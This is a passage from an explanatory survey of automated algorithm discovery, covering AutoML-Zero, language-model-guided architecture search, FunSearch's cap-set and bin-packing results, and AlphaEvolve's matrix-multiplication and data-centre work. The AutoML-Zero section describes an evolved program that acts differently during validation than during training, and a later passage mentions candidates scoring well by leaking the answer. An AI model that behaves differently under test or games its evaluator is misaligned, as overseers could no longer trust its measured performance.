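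Each candidate consists of three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup runs once. Then, for each training example, Predict runs on the input and Learn runs with the correct answer available. The evaluator then runs Predict alone on the validation examples and measures the error. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one of its arguments, or replaces a whole function with random instructions. The search loop is close to the one behind AmoebaNet, and it also removes the oldest candidate.

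Good programs are very rare in this space. Real and colleagues first measured how rare they are using linear regression, the task of fitting a straight-line relationship. They made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each function. Even so, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

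The next task was to imitate a small "teacher" neural network with random weights, again using a restricted list of operations. When the evaluator used a single teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote its weights into the program as constants, which scored well without any learning. When the evaluator used many teachers (100, for example), constants no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network with code for backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight should change.

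For a less guided test, the team allowed nearly all the operations and had the algorithms distinguish between two CIFAR-10 classes, such as two kinds of animal. They used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other 9 to choose among its results. They also compressed each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on the unseen pairs. Real and colleagues then tuned the best algorithm and tested it on full-size images held out from the start. It was right 84.06 percent of the time, against 82.22 percent for the two-layer network, which had received the same total computation for tuning. It also beat the network on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

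The winning program contained several known techniques, including adding noise to the inputs, multiplying inputs together, and scaling each gradient to a fixed length. It also summed its weights throughout training and used the sum for validation. This relied on the evaluator alternating Predict and Learn during training but running only Predict during validation. Predict ended by loading the summed weights, and Learn began by restoring the current ones, so the swap had no effect during training but left the summed weights in place during validation. This was a legitimate improvement, since human researchers average weights for much the same purpose, but the same trick could make a program behave differently under test for less legitimate purposes.

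In further experiments the population started from the rediscovered network, and what evolution added to it depended on the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, which discourages memorising, but none of the 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with only 3 of 30 when there was ten times as much training.

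AutoML-Zero used a lot of computation for a modest result. Each of the main experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores, generally for five days. One core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second because the tasks were small and the system reused scores for programs it recognised as equivalent to earlier ones. A run therefore covered something like ten trillion programs, compared with 20,000 for AmoebaNet. The resulting algorithm separates two classes of small pictures somewhat better than a simple textbook network. Human choices also shaped the search space. Its programs had no loops and handled one example at a time, so they could not express convolution or some other techniques that good image classifiers depend on. People also had to untangle the winning code by hand before they could tune it.

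DARTS and AutoML-Zero are at opposite ends of a trade-off between how easy a space is to search and how much the search contributes. Almost any candidate in the DARTS space is good, so the search takes little compute and contributes little. The result depends much more on selection in AutoML-Zero, where almost every candidate is worthless, but most of that selection goes into rediscovering what people already know.

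### Architecture search with language models

A language model offers a way around this trade-off. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) points out that a fixed list of operations allows new combinations of known parts, but anything else requires people to redesign the search space. A language model can edit the network's code directly, so the space is about as open as AutoML-Zero's, but the proposals start out close to designs that work.

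The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Linear attention is a family of language-model designs in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas in standard attention it grows with the square of the length. The system ran 1,773 experiments, and Xu and colleagues count 105 of the resulting architectures as state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, a hand-designed model, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another hand-designed model. The paper was originally titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title.

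The comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, seems overdone. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same two counts, describes the 105 more precisely as architectures that surpassed DeltaNet in a verification phase. So 6 percent of the attempts beat one baseline. That figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for a proposer that uses less compute, such as random edits to DeltaNet, given an equal budget. Comparisons of this kind made the earlier searches look less impressive. The system also started with about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on the subject, so it relied on a good deal of human design work from the start.

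The top score in a search tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if the attempts get no better. The best of Yang and colleagues' 214 random networks, for example, was half a point above the average with no search at all. *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026), a study in which a language model changes only the widths of a network's layers, notes that the best candidate is an order statistic, and therefore counts failed programs and runs that used the wrong data separately from valid results.

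Exploits are a risk here too. A language model learns to predict the next word, and a candidate whose code accidentally gives it access to that word will get an excellent score. *ASI-Evolve* describes explicit checks that no information leaks back from later in the text. It then validated five of the 105 architectures, chosen for their variety, at larger scale.

Language models also tend to narrow the search. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, report that current models have difficulty writing complex architectures that run, and that their proposals cluster around patterns from their training data. The paper's system takes modules from existing source code and rearranges them by fixed rules. A conventional algorithm that favours diversity sets the general direction of the search, and the language model makes only the remaining choices. *Large Language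 Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* still has the language model write the code, but estimates how novel each candidate is before training it, partly from how the untrained network responds to inputs.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a much smaller search, in which a team of AI agents evaluated 63 candidates and the researchers selected the highest-scoring one, Context-First DeltaNet. Linear attention models of this kind keep a matrix as a running memory of the text and correct it whenever it mispredicts. The new design adds a vector that supplies the same context to every query. The model first updates the vector using each error, then updates the matrix to fit the remaining error. Context-First DeltaNet modifies an existing model, GDN2. This helps explain how 63 evaluations could be enough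 when Zoph and Le needed 12,800.

After the search, the researchers trained the new design and three strong baselines, including GDN2, at about 1.3 billion parameters, a larger size than any used in the search. They found that the new design remained effective. This is better evidence than a score from the search itself, because the larger runs played no part in choosing the design. However, four of the five measures they used at that size were also in the smaller comparison, and 1.3 billion parameters is still small for a language model.

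## FunSearch: evolving short programs for cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch is an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes short Python functions. Google DeepMind published it in December 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues), which applies it to three problems in combinatorics and to online bin packing. In each case the model rewrote one function, and people wrote the rest of the program.

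### Cap sets

The best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors form a line. Three different vectors form a line if their digit-by-digit sum modulo 3 is all zeros. Modulo 3, 1 + 2 gives 0.

With one digit there are three vectors, and 0 + 1 + 2 = 0, so a cap set can contain only two of them. With two digits there are nine vectors and the largest cap set has four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 22 would break it, because 00 + 11 + 22 = 00. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and a cap set must avoid about seven million triples that sum to zero.

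FunSearch builds cap sets with a hand-written greedy procedure. A priority function gives every vector a number. The procedure takes the vector with the highest priority, rules out any vector that would now complete a line, and repeats until no vectors remain. The search begins with a priority function that returns 0 for every vector, and ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order. In two dimensions, the procedure with this starting function takes 00 and 01, which rule out 02, and then 10 and 11, which rule out the rest.

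In $n$ dimensions, this starting function selects the $2^n$ vectors that contain no 2. In three dimensions that is 8, one short of the maximum. A better function gives priority 1 to each vector $(a, b, c)$ with $c = a^2 + b^2$ modulo 3, and priority 0 to all others. The nine vectors that satisfy the equation form a cap set, as Lu (2026) shows in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, so the greedy procedure selects all nine. In eight dimensions the starting function yields 256 vectors, whereas the record before FunSearch was 496.

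### The loop

People supply the greedy procedure (the "skeleton"), an evaluator that counts the vectors in the finished set, and the starting function.

1. The system keeps ten islands of programs, each of which begins with a copy of the starting function. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it.
2. It puts both programs into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and names them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`.
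3. The language model writes the missing function, four times per prompt. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code, and it learned nothing during the search.
4. The evaluator runs the greedy procedure with each new function. It discards any that crash, give invalid output, or need more than 30 seconds or 2 gigabytes of memory.
5. The remaining functions join the island that their parents came from.

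To draw a program, the system first groups those that have identical scores on every test input. It chooses group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where a low temperature $T$ concentrates the choice on the best groups. Within the group it favours shorter programs. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. An island therefore works like a separate experiment, and the more successful experiments run for longer.

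The priority function can only return numbers, and the skeleton enforces the rule about lines, so a bad function produces a small cap set but never an invalid one. Bin packing has the same protection because the evaluator places the items.

### Why programs

The DeepMind team first tried to improve the list of vectors directly, using reinforcement learning, but this did not scale to large problems. Alhussein Fawzi, the FunSearch paper's corresponding author, described this to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who quotes the exchange in his critical review of FunSearch, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). Editing a list changes one vector at a time, whereas editing one line of a priority function can rearrange the whole set in a regular way. One of FunSearch's later results contains 237,984 vectors and is generated by a function about 20 lines long.

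FunSearch depends on good solutions having enough structure for a short program to describe them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that it loosely favours low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis objects that a brute-force program of about 40 lines would find the largest cap set in any dimension, given an impractically long time. By that measure every largest cap set is simple. The objection is correct, but in practice the 30-second limit means that FunSearch looks for programs that are both short and fast.

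### The 512-point set

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

The team then worked out the set's structure by hand. According to the paper's supplement, the first 128 vectors the greedy procedure chose were half of the 256 vectors that contain no zeros. To find out why it chose those 128, the researchers looked at the evolved code, which compared digits in mirrored positions. They found that at least two of three mirrored pairs must match. After further analysis, they could describe the whole set as four groups of 128 vectors, built much like the Hill cap, a known 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

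The record seems to have lasted. In his June 2026 lecture *FunSearch*, co-author Omar Fawzi (2026) still gave 512 as the result for eight dimensions, and Lu used the same set as a building block that November.

### The growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest one in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate, or capacity, is

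$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on $C$, because joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another produces a larger cap set in more dimensions. The 512-point set gives $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, which is lower than the Hill cap's $112^{1/6} \approx 2.196$, so the new record in eight dimensions did not by itself improve the bound.

The better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s that all have the same number $w$ of non-zero digits, in a different set of positions for each vector. For any three of the vectors, some position must contain the digits 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that one finite admissible set is enough to construct cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions.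 Fred Tyrrell found the previous bound, 2.2180, by searching for admissible sets with a SAT solver, a general program for solving logical constraints.

FunSearch first found a complete admissible set with 12 digits and 7 non-zeros, called $I(12,7)$, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the code generating it treated the digits in four groups of three, and checked that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1 percent of complete $I(12,7)$ sets have this symmetry, yet three of the five runs found a complete set, and all three found a symmetric one. The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to consider only symmetric sets. This made the search space much smaller, which allowed more digits, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

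Later work has improved on FunSearch's lower bound. *X-evolve* (2025), another search that uses language models, reached 2.2203 with a larger admissible set, and Eric Naslund then announced 2.22175. Lu proved a bound of 2.2292 with a new recursive construction, a gain about four times as large as FunSearch's. Lu's construction also relies on FunSearch's 512-point set; Lu deletes one digit from it and builds two seven-dimensional alphabets from the result. The best upper bound is still about 2.755, so these improvements are small compared with the remaining gap. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that multiplying copies of any single cap set never achieves the best possible growth rate.

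### Samples, costs and ablations

FunSearch sampled about two million programs to find the complete symmetric set $I(15,10)$, which has 3,003 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating such a run with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400. Only one in 35 of the eight-dimensional runs succeeded, so if they cost about the same, each success cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000. Admissible sets were far easier. All 15 runs reported in the supplement beat the old bound of 2.2180, though not all found a complete set.

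To see which parts of the system mattered, the team removed them one at a time and ran each version five times on $I(15,10)$.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the same starting prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton (the model writes code that orders all the vectors) | 0 of 5 |

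Five runs are too few to tell whether two successes are meaningfully better than one or none. The average sizes are more informative, and they fell most when the skeleton or the evolution was removed.

The team also replaced the language model with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. No run found the complete set, but the sets were still large enough to beat the old bound on the growth rate. A third version had no language model and made random edits from a list of operations. The researchers had tuned this list with FunSearch's best programs in mind, and kept having to add operations by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run remained at least 240 vectors short of the complete set. The largest set still reached over 90 percent of the full size, which was better than the team had expected.

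The biggest difference was in speed. According to figures the team gave Davis, FunSearch's best run started 1,161 vectors short and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model. It needed 88,548 calls to come within 75, and 1,732,100 to finish. The random version took more than a million programs to come within 800. The language model's knowledge of code therefore sped up early progress, but finding the last 75 vectors still took more than a million calls.

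A SAT solver did worse than FunSearch, even with 1,024 copies running in parallel for at least 50 hours each. On its own it solved nothing larger than $I(9,5)$, and with Tyrrell's hand-made constraints it reached $I(11,7)$. FunSearch found $I(12,7)$ before it was given any information about the symmetry.

### Bin packing

For online bin packing, FunSearch started from the best-fit heuristic and evolved the priority function that scores the bins. One set of runs trained on 20 sequences of 120 items, with item sizes from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. The tests for these runs used four public datasets of the same kind, OR1 to OR4, with increasing numbers of items. Other runs trained on five sequences of 5,000 items, with a bin capacity of 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that resembles many real scheduling loads.

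The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical lower bound, which an online rule generally cannot reach.

| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
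| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

These were held-out tests, and the advantage grew on sequences longer than those in training. The advantage was also repeatable, with the evolved rules averaging 0.44 percent on 10,000 items across ten Weibull runs. The team excluded functions that used the number of bins because these might have worked only at the training size.

The evolved rules fill a bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave plenty of room. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the fullest bin that can take it has 75 units free. Best fit uses that bin and leaves 15 units, which are wasted because no item is smaller than 20. Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez explain in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that the rule for the OR datasets avoids this by picking a bin where at most 7 units would be left over, if there is one.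 Otherwise it takes the first bin that would keep more than 21, opening a new one if necessary. Six of the code's 11 branches cover leftovers between these two limits and never affect the choice, because an empty bin always scores higher. The strategy needs many items to beat best fit, which does better on average with fewer than 90.

The Weibull rule is much harder to understand. It scores each bin using powers of the item size and the free space, then subtracts the neighbouring bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run the rule and watch its choices to work out what it did. It roughly follows the same strategy, with a threshold of about 20 units that appears nowhere in the code. This counts against the claim by Romera-Paredes and colleagues that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, although the claim held up well for cap sets, where reading the code led to a better search.

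### Other distributions

All of these tests drew item sizes from the same distribution as the training data. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared three FunSearch rules with two rules from the later system *Evolution of Heuristics* and five classic hand-designed ones on 12 other datasets, with 6,064 sequences in total. Best fit came first overall, and FunSearch's best OR rule came second, usually close behind. A second OR rule won outright on one dataset but ranked eighth of ten overall. The Weibull rule was the worst on every dataset, with almost 20 times as many excess bins as best fit. Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules changed little.

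The Weibull rule came within 0.03 percent of the lower bound on its own distribution, so its failure elsewhere comes from specialisation, because the evaluator rewarded good packing of only one kind of load. A company whose loads follow that distribution could still benefit from the rule.

A simpler method could probably provide the same benefit with less computation. Herrmann and Pallez reduced FunSearch's strategy to two adjustable thresholds, one for what counts as a tight fit and one for how much room to leave otherwise. With suitable values, their rules used 0.71 percent fewer bins than FunSearch's on the OR distribution and 0.12 percent fewer on the Weibull distribution. Finding the values took a few minutes on a laptop, and they can be reset for a new distribution. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them. They also found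 no earlier research on these distributions, so FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules on a problem that specialists had not tried to solve.

### Davis's criticisms

Davis considers FunSearch's mathematical results moderately interesting and no greater than those of several earlier AI systems. Davis's other main complaint is that the language model does shallow work. It receives two functions and writes a third, millions of times, without being told the problem or seeing the rest of the program. Even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability in this role.

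That is slightly overstated, because the model would have seen the name of the problem. The cap-set skeleton opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and the prompt keeps the skeleton's structure after removing the other functions. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree about the model's role. They believe it uses little context about the problem, and call it a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

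The skeleton is the other point of dispute. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that it leaves FunSearch to find the part that is usually hardest to devise. Davis replies that a good new skeleton is harder to devise than a good priority function, and that people had to keep the model from changing it. The ablation supports Davis on the skeleton's importance, and Omar Fawzi also calls the choice of skeleton crucial. Davis was surprised that the team had used such a simple greedy procedure, and suggested trying more sophisticated ones. The supplement partly answers this suggestion by reporting that the priority function did no better when it could take account of the vectors already chosen.

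Much of FunSearch was nevertheless general. The language model, the form of the prompts, the islands and the selection rules stayed essentially the same for every problem. People wrote a new skeleton, evaluator and starting function each time, and adjusted the time and memory limits. Some problems required much more knowledge than others. The cap-set skeleton contains little beyond the definition of a cap set. The skeleton for symmetric admissible sets encodes each group of three digits as one of seven types and lists 35 forbidden combinations, which rest on a theorem that the team had to prove first. People therefore contributed a lot to the 2.2202 bound, and Davis gives Jordan Ellenberg, the team's cap-set expert, 99.99 percent of the credit for the exchange that led to it. That seems too high, because the symmetry was in FunSearch's output before anyone thought to look for it.

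Davis also asked which other problems the team had tried, since the paper reports only successes, and expected FunSearch to be "one of the most niche and least promising" uses of AI in mathematics. That forecast now looks wrong, as by June 2026 Omar Fawzi described the approach as very widely applied, with its successor AlphaEvolve having helped on hundreds of mathematical problems.

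## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole code files

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Like FunSearch, it keeps a population of programs and asks language models to improve them. The models can now edit most of a program instead of one short function, and their prompts can include an explanation of the problem, so Davis's complaint about shallow use of the language model applies much less. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the design and its application to matrix multiplication, other open mathematical problems and Google's computing infrastructure.

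### One cycle

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, with comment lines around the blocks it may change. The rest of the program stays fixed, and a function named `evaluate` returns one or more scores. In one example, the program trains an image classifier, and the marked blocks contain the network, the optimizer and a list of settings to try.

AlphaEvolve begins each cycle by picking one program as the parent and several others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, to which the user can add equations, advice or whole research papers. The language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

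The model replies with edits, each giving the exact lines to find and the lines to replace them with. In the illustration, the parent program classifies 86.2 percent of images correctly. The model's edits increase the number of residual blocks (groups of layers) from three to six and switch to an optimizer that discourages large weights. Two of Google's Gemini models write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and writes most of them, while the slower and more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better idea.

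AlphaEvolve can evaluate programs in stages. It first runs a new program on a small test that catches broken code, then on harder tests, continuing only if the program does well enough at each stage. This saves a lot of computing, because a full evaluation can take around 100 compute-hours. If the user cares about a quality that is hard to score in code, such as simplicity, a separate call to a language model can grade it.

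Finally, the program enters the database with its scores. The database combines islands, as in FunSearch, with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. A mediocre program can therefore survive if it differs from the highest-scoring ones, and later contribute an idea missing from them. Many cycles run at once, so a slow evaluation does not hold up the others.

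### Changes from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare typical uses of the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators in parallel |
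| Scores | one | several at once |
| Language model | small, with no benefit from a larger one | the strongest available, with a clear benefit |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, results, feedback and background |

The fewer candidates a search needs, the longer it can spend evaluating each one. Evaluating a million candidates at 20 minutes each would take one processor 38 years. If a search needs only a few thousand, each candidate can train a neural network or run a long search of its own.

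Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so including them in the prompt leads to more varied proposals.

AlphaEvolve also lets users choose whether to evolve a function that constructs a solution directly, as in FunSearch, or a program that searches for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that functions that construct solutions directly work better when the solutions are highly symmetric, because such solutions have short descriptions, and that search programs work better otherwise. They evolved a search program for matrix multiplication.

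### Strassen's seven multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$ takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries of the product $C$ is a sum of two products, such as $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
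m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

For example, $m_3+m_5$ expands to $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel and leave $c_{12}$.

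Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, which makes it inefficient when the matrix entries are single numbers. But the entries can be blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so the number of multiplications determines how the running time grows with the size of the matrices (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each taking seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. The formulas work on blocks because they keep the $a$ terms on the left and the $b$ terms on the right, so they never assume that $ab = ba$, which is generally false for matrices.

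Mathematicians describe such methods with a tensor, which here is a three-dimensional array of numbers. Number the entries of each matrix from 1 to 4, row by row, and let $T_{ijk}$ be 1 if the product $a_i b_j$ appears in $c_k$, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, $T$ has 64 entries, eight of which are 1. A method with $R$ multiplications is a way of writing this array as a sum of $R$ simple terms:

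$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u^{(r)}_i\,v^{(r)}_j\,w^{(r)}_k.$$

Each term is one multiplication. The numbers $u$ are the coefficients of the $a$ entries in the left factor, $v$ are the coefficients of the $b$ entries in the right factor, and $w$ are the coefficients with which the product is added to the entries of $C$. For $m_3$, $u$ is (1, 0, 0, 0), $v$ is (0, 1, 0, −1) and $w$ is (0, 1, 0, 1), since $m_3$ is added to $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$. The smallest possible $R$ is the rank of the tensor.

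Strassen's formulas show that the rank for 2×2 matrices is at most 7. Good decompositions quickly become hard to find as the matrices grow. The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 4,096 entries, and finding a decomposition with 48 terms means solving for 2,304 unknown numbers.

### From 49 to 48

One standard approach starts with random values for these numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent until the sum is close to $T$. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from a basic program of this kind. Each candidate was therefore an optimizer that ran its own search for decompositions.

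The evaluator ran each optimizer on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. For each size, it scored the optimizer on the lowest rank it reached and the fraction of starts that reached that rank. Ranks are whole numbers and rarely improve, so the fraction allowed selection to favor some optimizers over others that had reached the same rank.

Gradient descent might leave a value at 0.4998 when the exact formula needs 0.5, which makes the result only approximately right. The error cannot always be removed, because for some tensors a sum with too few terms can come arbitrarily close without ever being exact. An evaluator that accepted small errors could therefore reward a rank that no exact method achieves. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded every value to the nearest integer or half-integer so that it credited only exact decompositions. The prompt also asked for optimizers whose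 solutions come out close to such values.

After 15 successful mutations, the optimizer differed from the original in many places. It started from smaller values, added random noise that faded during the run, and limited the size of the numbers in a repeating cycle. It also occasionally replaced values at random, and it penalised values far from an integer or half-integer, with a weight that grew over time.

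This search found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. For 56 years nobody had found a decomposition with fewer than 49 for the rational, real or complex numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system specialised for this task, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they do not correspond to tensor decompositions, so they cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

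AlphaEvolve improved the best known rank for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix from 93 to 90. It matched the records for 3×3 matrices (23) and 5×5 matrices (93). Most of these results came from the plain starting program, but for some sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

Outsiders could easily check the 48-multiplication formula because it is a finite list of coefficients. A contributor to the Lean proof assistant community's Zulip chat expanded it with computer algebra and found that it matched ordinary matrix multiplication. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into a 48-multiplication formula with rational coefficients, which removed the need for complex numbers. This helps with real matrices because multiplying two complex numbers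 takes at least three real multiplications.

The practical gain is small. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves about 2 percent each time a program splits a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks. With full recursion, the number of steps for $n \times n$ matrices grows as $n^{2.792}$ instead of Strassen's $n^{2.807}$, and theorists had long known methods with much lower exponents.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

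The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It is at least 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. For about 40 years, upper bounds on ω came from Strassen's "laser method". Recent versions of it turn the search for a better bound into a large optimization problem. The unknowns are mostly probability distributions, and any values that satisfy the constraints prove a bound.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used this approach to lower the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first rewrote the problem to run efficiently on GPUs, which let them optimize nearly 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000. Their own gradient-based optimizer lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then edited the optimizer's code, with each candidate running for about five hours on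 one GPU and starting from the best solution its parent had found. This brought the total improvement to 0.000162, about 40 percent of which came from AlphaEvolve.

The bound does not depend on the evolved optimizer being correct, because Dupont and colleagues rounded its solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything in rational arithmetic. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so numerical error could only weaken the certified bound.

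They expected larger improvements to need new mathematical ideas, and another AI system produced such ideas within weeks. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that OpenAI lowered the upper bound on ω below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. On 24 November it published a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a separate, constructive proof of the upper bound, starting from a way to compute several polynomial products with fewer multiplications.

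Meanwhile, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered AlphaEvolve's figure by another 0.00002 with the same kind of optimization problem. The drop to 9/4 was thousands of times larger. AlphaEvolve could not have found the 9/4 bound in this set-up, because its evaluator scored only solutions to one optimization problem, and the new proofs did not start from that problem. None of these bounds speeds up matrix multiplication on real computers. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would be faster only for impossibly large matrices.

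### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's practical results came from more ordinary code. Borg, the system that manages Google's data centres, assigns incoming jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. This is a form of online bin packing in which every item has two sizes. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was using and produced this one:

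```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The first two lines calculate the fractions of the machine's free processors and free memory that the job would use. The first two terms of the score penalise large fractions. The last two penalise a mismatch between the fractions, because these terms add up to 2 when the fractions are equal and to more when they differ.

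Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory (GB) | Processor fraction | Memory fraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B scores worst even though it has more free memory than A. After two such jobs, B would have no processors left and 48 gigabytes of stranded memory, whereas A would be exactly full. C scores best, so the rule ranks the emptier of two equally balanced machines higher, while best fit ranks it lower.

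Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The winning rule beat the existing one, and Google deployed it across its fleet. Measurements after the launch matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

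Borg first determines which machines are available and suitable for a job, and the evolved function only helps to rank those, so a bad rule could have wasted capacity without sending a job to a machine unable to run it. The team preferred AlphaEvolve's rule to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, because the rule performed better and because engineers can read, debug and predict the behavior of a few lines of code.

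### Kernels and circuits

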